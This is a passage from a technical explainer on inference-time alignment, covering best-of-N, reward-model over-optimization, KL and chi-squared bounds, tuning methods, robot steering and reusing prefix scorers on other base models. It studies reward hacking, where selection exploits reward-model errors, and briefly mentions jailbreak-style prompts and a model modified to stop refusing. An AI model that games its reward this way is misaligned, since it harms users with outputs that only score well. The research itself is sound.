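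Lin and Zhang also tested best-of-N and GGRO on the MMLU-Pro validation set with increasing amounts of time per question. GGRO's accuracy rose throughout. Best-of-N's accuracy rose at first and then fell, even though the reward of the responses it selected kept rising.

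## When the reward model is wrong

Drawing more samples makes best-of-N more likely to find a good response, but also more likely to find one that the reward model overrates. Suppose a base model writes a particular bad response with probability 0.001, and the reward model scores it above every other response. Best-of-N returns the bad response whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ. This is about 1% for N = 10 and 63% for N = 1,000.

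The table assumes that the bad response is the worst one the base model can write, and that the reward model ranks all the others correctly.

| N | Probability of returning the bad response | Win rate according to the reward model | True win rate | Bound on KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 1.40 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 93.9% | 2.47 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.0% | 89.6% | 3.62 |
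| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.9% | 36.8% | 5.91 |

As N grows, the win rate according to the reward model keeps rising, but the true win rate peaks at about N = 31 and then collapses. A single error that affects one response in a thousand is enough to cause this over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, using a design that later studies copied. They trained proxy reward models on the preferences of a fixed "gold" reward model, which stood in for the true reward. As N grew, the gold reward of the responses selected by best-of-N rose at first and then fell.

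### Why a small KL divergence does not guarantee safety

The bound of 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000 is well below the 10-nat limit that Mudgal and colleagues used in their comparisons. KL divergence averages over all responses and takes no account of which ones are harmful. Raising the probability of an outcome from p to q requires a divergence of only

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

A policy can therefore raise the bad response's probability from 0.1% to 10% with a KL divergence of 0.37 nats from the base model, which is less than the 0.64-nat bound for best-of-4. If the base model writes the response once in a million attempts, raising its probability to 10% requires 1.06 nats.

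Best-of-N is safer than this worst case because it can't make any response more than N times as likely as under the base model. Best-of-4 returns the bad response at most 0.4% of the time. The tilted distribution has no such limit, since its probabilities grow exponentially with the reward.

A KL penalty can fail badly when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose a fraction 1/t² of base-model responses have scores that are too high by more than t points. One response in a trillion is then overrated by more than a million points. A policy that returns such responses for one request in a thousand gains over 1,000 points of average proxy reward, with no benefit to users, at a divergence of about 0.02 nats from the base model. If the fraction were exp(−t) instead, the same change would add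 only about 0.03 points. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that RLHF with a KL penalty can still over-optimize under heavy-tailed error.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so an enormous error has no more influence than a small one that also reaches the top. Heavy-tailed errors can still cause trouble at large N. If quality and error are independent and only the error has a heavy tail, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and the selected response's true quality drifts back towards the base model's average. If both instead follow normal distributions with the same spread, half of every gain in score is a gain in true quality. Training on the calibrated reward, as InfAlign does, removes the heavy tail because that reward never exceeds 1, but it does not correct mistaken rankings.

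### How coverage limits every method

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how well any selection method can do with an imperfect reward model. The method can sample from the base model and has access to each sample's reward-model score r̂ and its probability under the base model, but not to its true reward r*. Both rewards lie between 0 and a maximum R.

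The analysis measures the reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error on the base model's own responses:

ε² = average of (r̂ − r*)² over responses drawn from π_ref.

It measures success by regret, the amount by which the method's expected true reward falls short of that of some better policy π*. The remaining quantity is the coverage coefficient,

C = average of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from π*.

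If π* is the base model restricted to the best 1% of its responses, C is 100. A larger C means the base model gives less probability to the desired responses.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a case in which the regret is at least

¼ √(C · ε²).

With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra computation cannot reduce it, because the missing information is about the true reward.

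The limit arises because ε² is an average. An error of size δ that affects a fraction p of the base model's responses adds pδ² to that average. If p is 1% and ε is 0.05, the error on those responses can be as large as 0.5. A reward model can therefore be accurate on almost everything the base model writes but still badly wrong about the rare responses that best-of-N is most likely to return.

### Where best-of-N falls short

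For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues bound the regret, up to a constant factor, by

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²).

The first term falls with N because a larger batch is more likely to contain a response as good as those of π*. The second term grows with N because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely. The reward model's mean squared error on the responses best-of-N returns is therefore at most Nε², and its average error is at most the square root of that. In the opening example, if the reward model gives the bad response a reward of 1 instead of 0 and makes no other errors, ε² is 0.001. At N = 1,000, the second term is 1, and the actual average error is 0.63.

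Choosing N to balance the two terms gives regret that scales as ε^(2/3), while the lower bound scales as ε. With ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants, coverage and logarithms. A better analysis would not close this gap, because the paper constructs cases with good coverage in which best-of-N has regret of order ε^(2/3) or worse at every N.

Best-of-N does match the ideal rate under a stricter condition, which replaces C, the average of π*/π_ref, with C∞, the ratio's largest value over all responses. If π* is the base model restricted to correct answers, the ratio is the same for every correct answer, so C∞ equals C. If quality varies continuously and π* strongly favours the very best responses, C∞ can be exponentially large while C stays small.

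### Pessimism through rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. For a policy π with coverage coefficient C_π, the χ² divergence from the base model is (C_π − 1)/2. The average reward error under π is at most √(C_π · ε²), so penalising C_π limits the harm that reward errors can do.

The policy that maximises average r̂ minus β times the χ² divergence is

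π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × max{0, (r̂(x, y) − ν)/β},

where ν is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight on each response grows linearly with its score, whereas in the tilted distribution it grows exponentially.

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 0.5, the χ² policy never returns A, and it returns B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, for an average proxy reward of 1.4. A tilted distribution with the same average proxy reward returns B 33% of the time and C 54% of the time. If the reward model is wrong about C and people value it no more than A, the true expected reward is 0.60 for the χ² policy and 0.33 for the tilt. The χ² policy's advantage would shrink or reverse if the reward model were wrong about a common response, because the χ² penalty mainly protects against mistakes about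 rare ones.

The method samples from this policy in two stages:

1. It draws N responses, scores them, and finds the ν at which the weights max{0, (r̂ − ν)/β} average 1.
2. It goes through N further responses and accepts each one with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (R − ν)/β. It returns the first response it accepts, or one extra sample if it accepts none.

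This requires on the order of R/β samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas rejection sampling from the tilted distribution can require about exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, R/β is 20 and exp(R/β) is about 485 million.

With β = √(ε²/C), the regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. This guarantee continues to hold as N grows, because β controls the caution and N only controls how closely the samples follow the intended policy. Performance can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level. The operator usually knows neither ε nor C, so in practice they tune β on examples with known answers.

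The experiments compared best-of-8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism on school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and competition mathematics (MATH). The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini. Each cell lists best-of-8,192 first, then InferenceTimePessimism.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
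| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism was ahead in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured it, because the researchers chose the best β for each case and kept N fixed for best-of-N. They point out that answers in these tests are either right or wrong, so C∞ equals C and the theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N should be nearly optimal. The experiments support the claim that InferenceTimePessimism avoids large losses at high N, but they do not test its theoretical advantage over tuned best-of-N, because that would require graded rewards.

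### When the goal is win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N than Huang and colleagues did in their paper, which Block co-wrote. They argue that the size of the true reward often means little, since people usually supply only comparisons between responses. They therefore measure success by the true win rate against the base model.

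They also replace squared error with pairwise error, ε_pw, which is the average disagreement between the reward model and the true reward about which of two base-model responses is better. A reversed ranking counts as 1, and a tie under only one of the rewards counts as one half. In the opening example, ε_pw is about 0.002, because about two pairs in a thousand include the bad response and the reward model ranks those pairs backwards.

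To measure coverage, they add up the part of π*'s probability that exceeds M times the base model's probability:

E_M = sum over responses of max{0, π*(y | x) − M · π_ref(y | x)}.

If π* is the base model restricted to its best 1%, E_M is zero for any M of at least 100.

The regret of best-of-N in win rate is then at most a constant times

N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N / log(1/ε_pw).

They also prove that for any method there are cases where the regret is at least a constant times the smallest possible value of M · ε + E_M, where ε is the allowed pairwise error. The two bounds match apart from the logarithm, so best-of-N with the right N is essentially optimal. The analysis extends to win rates against another model, such as GPT-4, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to how much more likely any response can be under that model than under the base model.

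Too large an N still causes over-optimization. Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw N responses and return one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. M sets how selective the method is, and raising N only makes the cutoff more accurate. In the opening example with N = 1,000 and M = 25, the method chooses among the top 40 responses. On average, one of the 40 is the bad response, so the method returns it about 2.5% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. The true win rate is about 96%, slightly higher than best-of-N achieves at any N. The operator must still choose M, and the ideal value depends on the pairwise error and coverage, which are unknown.

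Sriraman and Block also prove that the χ² policy's regret in win rate can exceed this method's by an arbitrarily large factor, even with the best β. The χ² weights depend on the numerical scores, whereas win rate depends only on the order of the true rewards.

These theorems do not contradict those of Huang and colleagues, because the two sets concern different goals and make different assumptions about the reward model. For example, suppose a reward model gives the same top score to 1% of base-model responses. A tenth of these are truly worth 1,000, the rest are worth 1, and all other responses are worth 0. Best-of-N at large N picks from the top-scoring group at random. Its win rate is about 99.5%, compared with 99.95% for a method that always finds the most valuable responses, but its expected reward is about 101, compared with 1,000 for that method.

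The two error measures also differ sharply for this reward model. Its pairwise error is only about 0.00001, because it fails to separate two responses only when both are in the top group. Its root mean squared error is at least 30, whatever top score it gives. Huang and colleagues' lower bound relies on cases like this, in which rare responses have very different true rewards. Sriraman and Block note that such cases barely affect win rate.

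Small squared error does not guarantee small pairwise error either. If nearly all responses are almost equally good, tiny errors in the scores can reverse many comparisons. When every response is either right or wrong, maximizing accuracy also maximizes the win rate, which equals one half plus half the gain in accuracy over the base model. Both papers find tuned best-of-N close to optimal in that setting.

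Which result matters more depends on how much harm a failure would do. A dangerous answer and a slightly dull one each count as one lost comparison in the win rate. In the opening example, N = 31 has the best win rate but returns the bad response 3% of the time. That rate might be acceptable if the bad response is an awkward summary, but not if it contains instructions that could injure someone.

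### Choosing the strength from a sample of true scores

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes HedgeTune, a procedure that finds the turning point directly. It needs a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. The calibration happens only once, so a stronger but more expensive judge could supply the true scores.

HedgeTune first converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. It then solves for the setting at which a small increase in selection strength no longer changes the average true reward. For best-of-N, the condition is

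average of r*(u) × (1/N + log u) over the responses best-of-N returns = 0,

where r*(u) is the true reward at percentile u. For soft best-of-N with a fixed N, the condition is that r*(u) and u have zero covariance among the responses it returns. As long as higher percentiles still go with better responses in that group, raising the reward strength λ helps. Once the relationship reverses, raising it further does harm.

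The paper's main theorem, as printed, is too broad. It states that for any bounded true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction as the selection strengthens or has exactly one turning point, which would make the search easy. But suppose the true reward is 1 for proxy percentiles from 0 to 50 and from 90 to 99.9, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-N then has an average true reward of 0.60 at N = 1, 0.39 at N = 3, 0.93 at N = 30 and 0.37 at N = 1,000, which requires at least two turning points. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-N if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises. An operator who is unsure whether the true reward meets this condition should check several settings instead of trusting the first solution.

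The paper also calls reward hacking inevitable, although its theorem allows the true reward to improve steadily. Whether the true reward declines depends on what kind of errors the reward model makes.

Khalaf and colleagues introduce another way to control the strength, Best-of-Poisson. It runs best-of-N with a random N, which is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Since μ can take any positive value, the operator can adjust the strength continuously. If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence exceeds that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward by at most 0.007 nats. Like best-of-N, it over-optimizes if μ is too high.

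A synthetic experiment used 60,000 generated responses to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and true scores at the top of the range. From roughly N = 50 onwards, soft best-of-N with the tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N, even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses.

A more realistic experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true scores, and small 44-million-parameter models trained on its preferences served as proxies. In some runs, 25% of the training labels were wrong. Where best-of-N over-optimized, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ reached the peak true reward without the later decline. Where the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best λ was zero, so the best policy was the base model. The experiment shows that tuning can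 find a good λ when true scores are available. It doesn't show how often human preferences would follow the same curve, because the true scores came from another learned model.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Using a single setting for all responses means distrusting every high score equally. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of individual responses that differ from the base model's usual output. They describe InferenceTimePessimism as too conservative because it can also suppress good responses that are slightly unusual.

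Their method, called caution, uses the reward model's internal activations, the numbers that its network computes before producing a score. A small second network learns to predict these activations from the prompt and response, using only responses that the base model generated for a set of training prompts. Its predictions should be accurate on familiar text and poor on unfamiliar text. At decoding time, the system selects the response with the highest value of

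r̂(x, y) − w × (squared prediction error),

where w is the strength of the penalty.

This requires access to the reward model's internals, but training the predictor doesn't require correct answers or human ratings. However, the best value of w depends on how unreliable the reward model is, which an operator can't learn from unlabelled prompts alone.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model, and trained the predictor only on GSM8K prompts. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

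| Benchmark | Reward model only | Caution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and also raised the peak. On the two harder benchmarks, selecting by familiarity alone beat combining familiarity with the reward model's scores. Using the reward model there was worse than using none, and subtracting a penalty from its scores only partly reduced the harm.

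Accuracy varied little once the penalty was strong enough. On GSM8K, with scores and prediction errors on a common scale, Yu and colleagues varied the share of the selection that depended on caution. Accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% without caution, 76.0% with a share of 0.4, and between 79.8% and 81.0% with shares of 0.6 to 1. Predicting a random network's features instead of the reward model's activations lowered the best accuracy to 74.9%.

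The larger predictors had about half the prediction error of the small ones but were not better detectors. Accuracy at N = 512 was 78% to 80% with the larger predictors and 81% to 82% with the small ones. A predictor that also fits unusual text well can no longer distinguish it from familiar text.

Some of the gain from caution may come from preferring answers in the expected format. The reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to one word problem first out of 1,000 responses. The solution did not put its answer in the required format, and caution moved it to 996th. For another problem, caution moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Preferring the expected format is useful on these benchmarks but would matter less in open-ended writing. Preferring familiar responses also does not protect against errors the base model makes often.

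### A test on robot actions

Selecting outputs by an imperfect score causes similar problems outside language. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied best-of-N to a robot controller that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. The controller proposed N short sequences of actions, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each. The system carried out the sequence with the best combined score for safety and progress on the task, then repeated the process.

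The researchers deliberately made the simulator wrong in one of three ways: they added random errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, made the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, or made it respond too strongly. The tests took place entirely in simulation, so a correct copy of the simulator could supply the true outcomes. The tests covered 60 task cases, with ten attempts at each.

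Averaged over all cases and error types, more samples still helped. Increasing N from 1 to 75 raised the share of attempts that finished the task safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and reduced safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, safe completion rose to 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%. The errors removed about half of the gain in safe completion and four-fifths of the reduction in violations.

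Some groups of tasks did show a clear decline. On the hardest tasks involving simulated human hands, where the predictions made the arm respond too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers highlighted these groups because they showed the effect strongly, so the figures do not measure how common it is.

A safety filter based on the same simulator would not solve the problem. In a test with errors in object positions, the system considered only actions that the simulator predicted to be safe and selected the one with the best progress score. The number of unsafe actions it selected rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75, because more candidates meant more chances to select an action that the simulator had wrongly predicted to be safe.

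Soft best-of-N with N = 75 helped modestly. The table compares ordinary best-of-75 with the soft version at the setting the researchers highlighted for each error. The soft version divides scores by their typical spread, then multiplies them by the strength.

| Simulator error | Strength | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
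| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Errors in object positions | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

If the 600 attempts per setting are independent, the largest gain in safe completion is only about 1.5 standard errors. The researchers also compared four strengths on the same cases they used to report the results, which tends to overstate how well the best one works. No single strength was best for both measures under every error, so to choose one, an operator would need to know roughly how the simulator fails or have true outcomes to tune on.

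Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the weights of safety and progress. They fitted the weights to scores from the accurate simulator, which a real robot would not have. On the hardest human-safety tasks with an over-responsive arm, the new weights raised safe completions under soft selection from 34 to 43 out of 50. Across the 57 held-out cases, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the fitted weights reduced safe completion and increased violations.

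## Whether a scorer works on a different base model

Developers often replace their base models, and having to train a new prefix scorer each time makes steering a frozen model less convenient. Reusing the old scorer, or training one on a small model and using it to steer a large one, would take less compute. Whether this works depends on what the scorer has learned to predict.

### Why a value function belongs to one model

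The value of a partial response depends on which model completes it, even when the text and the reward function stay the same.

Suppose a model can start answering a mathematics problem by either deriving the answer or recalling it. A small model is right 30% of the time when it starts a derivation, because it tends to make mistakes along the way, and 50% of the time when it recalls an answer. For a larger model, the figures are 90% and 60%. If a correct answer has a reward of 1, a perfect scorer for the small model gives the derivation a value of 0.3 and the recalled answer 0.5. It therefore steers every model towards recall, including the larger one, which is right more often when it derives the answer.

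The table assumes that the larger model, left alone, starts each way half the time.

| | No steering | Small model's scorer, λ = 4 | Larger model's own scorer, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of starting a derivation | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Probability of a correct answer | 75% | 69% | 83% |

As λ increases, accuracy approaches 60% with the small model's scorer and 90% with the larger model's own scorer. More training data from the small model would not help, because its scorer already predicts that model perfectly.

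A large difference in ability does not by itself cause this problem. Token-level steering depends only on differences between scores, so if the larger model succeeded 70% of the time with derivations and 90% with recall, the small model's scorer would work exactly as well as the larger model's own. Transfer fails when the two models differ in which openings they complete well. This seems less likely for a reward such as politeness, where a rude opening is bad whichever model continues it, than for problem-solving, where an opening's value depends on how well the model can finish it.

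A scorer may also predict poorly if the new model writes text unlike anything in the scorer's training data, even where the two models' true values agree.

### Reward models for complete responses

A reward model that judges only complete responses avoids the first problem, since no model has to continue the text. A correct derivation deserves the same reward whichever model wrote it. But developers still train the reward model on outputs from particular models, and its errors may be larger on outputs from a different one.

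*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) took reward models trained on a Mistral model's solutions to mathematics problems and used them for best-of-N on two other mathematics models. Outcome reward models, which judge only the finished solution, performed worse on the unfamiliar text. On OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, a stronger model, all three types of reward model still improved on the single-answer accuracy of 66.2%, but they were less reliable, and the researchers saw reward hacking.

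The same shift can happen within one model family. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) points out that a policy moves away from the data used to train its reward model as RLHF proceeds.

A process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, can have both problems. If it is trained to predict how often some model reaches the right answer from each step, it is a value function for that model.

### Transfer within a model family

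Mudgal and colleagues tested transfer to learn how often a production system would need a new prefix scorer. They trained scorers on PaLM 2-XXS with CD-Q, then used them unchanged on two larger models, steering PaLM 2-S for reply length and PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both cases, CD-Q performed about as well as best-of-N on the new model.

This shows that the scorers remained useful, but not how much performance they lost when the model changed. Measuring that loss would require training scorers on the larger models too. Comparing against best-of-N is an imperfect substitute. On the original model, CD-Q failed to match best-of-N for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the scorer did better relative to best-of-N on a model it wasn't trained on. Length is also an easy reward to transfer, because a model that writes longer replies adds a similar amount to every candidate's score.

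In another experiment, they used a scorer trained for the base model to steer a version fine-tuned with Direct Preference Optimization. The fine-tuned model was already about 2.5 nats from the base model, and blockwise decoding with N = 8 added about another 2.5. At this total of 5 nats, the combination matched blockwise decoding on the base model with N = 32, using a quarter of the samples. At higher divergences, the combination had a slightly better win rate.

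The saving in samples is more certain than the divergence figure, because KL divergences do not generally add when one steered policy becomes the starting point for another. If rewards follow a normal distribution and both stages tilt towards the same reward, two steps of 2.5 nats end up 10 nats from the base model. But the figure for blockwise decoding is an upper bound, and the actual divergence from that stage may be smaller, so the true total could be above or below 5 nats.

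*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem that values based on unsteered completions are wrong for the steered model. Its method, Iterative Value Refinement, trains a scorer on four base-model responses per prompt, steers the base model with it, and then trains the scorer on the steered responses. In a dialogue experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the second round raised the average reward from about 2.8 to 3.1, and a third raised it only to 3.15.

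They also tested whether a scorer trained on responses from one size of Llama could steer other sizes. The scorer had 1 billion parameters, and its training responses came from a 3-billion-parameter model. The decoder used a blockwise tree search. The scores appear to be average rewards from the reward model that labelled the training data.

| Model being steered | Without steering | With steering | Gain |
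|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −7.71 | 3.78 | 11.49 |
| 3 billion (source of the training responses) | 1.56 | 13.34 | 11.78 |
| 8 billion | 7.67 | 20.42 | 12.75 |

The gains on the two new models were about as large as on the original, so transferring the scorer caused no obvious loss. However, the researchers did not train separate scorers on the 1-billion and 8-billion models, and those might have done better. If the evaluation did use the same reward model as training, it also could not detect over-optimization. The steered 3-billion model scored almost 6 points higher than the unsteered 8-billion one, which could mean that its answers were much better or that the search found text the reward model scores too highly.

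A smaller experiment on safety did include a scorer trained on each model. Liu, Li and colleagues trained one scorer on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another on responses from a version that someone else had modified to stop it refusing requests. They tried both scorers on both models, using 200 prompts designed to get around safety training. A separate classifier judged whether each response was safe.

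| Model being steered | No scorer | Scorer from the aligned model | Scorer from the unaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 92.9% safe | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Unaligned | 65.3% safe | 81.0% | 86.2% |

The unaligned model's scorer did better on both models, whereas each model should have done best with its own scorer if a close match between scorer and model mattered most. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that the unaligned model produced more varied training data. This makes sense, because a scorer needs examples of unsafe responses to learn what to avoid, and the aligned model produced few of them. But with only 200 prompts, the difference on the aligned model is about three responses, and even the five-point difference on the unaligned model could be due to the choice of prompts.

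### Using a small scorer to steer a much larger model

*Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested a much wider range of sizes. Its scorer is a language model that outputs a number for every token in the vocabulary instead of predicting a reward, and the decoder adds these numbers to the base model's logits. Training freezes the base model and adjusts the scorer until the sum of the two reproduces a set of example conversations. The scorer therefore learns how fine-tuning would change the logits, which is similar to what the ratio of aligned to unaligned models represents in DeRa.

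They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter scorer with a base model of the same size, and a 7-billion-parameter scorer with Llama 2 7B. The table compares the scorers with full fine-tuning on the same conversations. Each cell gives the score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations out of 10, followed by accuracy on GSM8K math problems.

| Base model | Full fine-tuning | 1.1-billion scorer | 7-billion scorer |
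|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.93 / 10.6% | 4.62 / 4.7% | 5.96 / 13.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.23 / 18.7% | 4.74 / 6.7% | 6.34 / 18.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.08 / 35.6% | 4.92 / 12.4% | 6.56 / 27.9% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 5.47 / 15.4% | 3.94 / 3.8% | 5.64 / 12.0% |

The 7-billion-parameter scorer transferred almost perfectly to the 13-billion model, but with the 70-billion model it performed well below fine-tuning. The small scorer did much worse, reaching about a third of the fine-tuned 70-billion model's accuracy in mathematics. One likely reason is that it learned to correct the mistakes of a 1.1-billion model, and these corrections override better predictions from the 70-billion model.

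A simple change to training supports this explanation. Lu and colleagues penalized large changes to the logits, so that the scorer would alter the base model's output only when this clearly helped. On the 70-billion model, the penalty doubled the small scorer's GSM8K accuracy to 24.9% and raised its MT-Bench score to 5.37. But it worsened the toxicity score on ToxiGen from 42.1 to 70.0, where lower is better, so it suppressed some useful changes too. Training the scorer with the 1.1-, 7- and 13-billion models in turn helped less, reaching 15.8% on GSM8K.

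Another scorer could see the base model's next-token probabilities as well as the text. It did slightly better than the text-only scorer on the model it was trained with but worse on a larger model, because seeing the probabilities made it more dependent on the original model.

The scorer's training data also mattered. A 1.1-billion-parameter scorer trained on 7 million instructions, with an emphasis on mathematics and code, brought the 70-billion-parameter model to 44.0% on GSM8K. The fully fine-tuned model in the table scored lower, but it was trained on general conversations, so the comparison does not show that steering beats fine-tuning.

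A small scorer can slow a large model considerably. Adding the 1.1-billion-parameter scorer to the 70-billion-parameter model increased the time to generate 1,024 tokens from 40 to 75 seconds, although Lu and colleagues had not optimised the scorer's code.

*GenARM* reports that its token-by-token reward model, with 7 billion parameters, can steer a frozen model with 70 billion. Training the reward model does not involve the model it will steer, so developers can pair it with different base models. The paper proves that this form of reward model can represent any reward over complete responses, up to a constant for each prompt. It can therefore define the same tilted distribution as an ordinary reward model, for any base model.

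The theorem does not guarantee that token-by-token sampling reaches that distribution. The decoder renormalises the probabilities at every token without accounting for how well the base model will complete each candidate. In the mathematics example, whether the decoder should favour derivation or recall depends on the base model's success rates, which fixed token rewards do not contain.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who steered larger GPT-2 models with the smallest one, also tried this at a larger scale. They used the log-ratio of a tuned and an untuned 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model to steer individual tokens, and a separate scorer to rank blocks of 30 tokens. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length.

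| Base model | No steering | Token steering | Block ranking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.0% | 10.1% | 13.8% | 16.5% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.9% | 16.1% | 19.3% | 20.7% |

Token steering alone made little difference on either model, and the small drop on the larger one is within the sampling error for 805 prompts. Block ranking helped both models. The combined method gained 6.4 points on the 7-billion-parameter model but only 3.8 on the 70-billion-parameter one.

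Size alone cannot explain the smaller gain, because the method worked well on two models from another developer. It raised Mistral 7B's win rate from 19.5% to 26.5% and the larger Mixtral 8x7B's from 25.6% to 33.8%. These gains are from the best variant for each model, so they may be somewhat overstated.

### Letting an aligned model finish the text

*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) estimates token values without moving a trained scorer to another base model. It starts with an already aligned model, for example one trained with Direct Preference Optimization. For each candidate token, this model generates completions of the response, and an ordinary reward model scores them. The average score estimates the token's value, and the decoder uses it to adjust the aligned model's next-token probabilities.

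This addresses the weakness of Controlled Decoding in the earlier A-or-B example, where both first tokens had a value of 0.5. A model aligned at λ = 4 almost always chooses the good ending after B, so its completions give B a value of 0.98 and the decoder correctly favours B.

The available model can help even if it was aligned with a different reward, r′ instead of r. If its training reached the exact optimum at penalty β, the formula for the tilted distribution implies that reweighting its responses by exp((r − r′)/β) gives the response distribution of a model aligned with r. When the two rewards differ greatly, though, a few rare responses will carry most of the weight, so the estimates will be noisy.

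Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method achieved up to 1.45 times the average reward of Controlled Decoding, and that GPT-4 rated its responses as good or better in up to 67% of comparisons. Some of this advantage may come from starting with an aligned model. The method also requires a lot of computation. With ten candidates per token and one completion for each, a 100-token response would require roughly 50,000 extra tokens.

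### When the models have different tokenizers

Combining logits token by token requires a shared vocabulary, but models from different families often split text differently. For example, one tokenizer might split "steering" into "steer" and "ing", and another into "ste" and "ering". If the scorer favours "steer", the base model has no matching token to make more likely.

Lu and colleagues build a mapping between the vocabularies by comparing how the two tokenizers split the same text:

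1. Both tokenizers process a large set of texts.
2. For each text, the program computes the edit distance between tokens, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.
3. It finds the alignment of the two token sequences with the lowest total distance, keeping both in order. In the example, it pairs "steer" with "ste" and "ing" with "ering".
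4. It counts how often each pair occurs and turns the counts into a matrix, which converts the base model's logits to the scorer's vocabulary at every step.

The mapping loses information. "Ste" might also begin "stem" or "sterile", so a preference for "steer" can spread to unrelated words. When Lu and colleagues used the matrix to translate token sequences from the texts it was trained on, the results overlapped with the correct sequences by only 42% on average.

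Their steering results were correspondingly weak. They used 1.1-billion-parameter scorers with the Llama 2 vocabulary to steer Llama 3 8B, and only the scorer trained with several base models in turn led to acceptable text. With it, Llama 3 8B could hold a basic conversation but did worse than with scorers that used Llama 3's own vocabulary. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to cases where one token maps to several, which give the model token sequences it has rarely seen.

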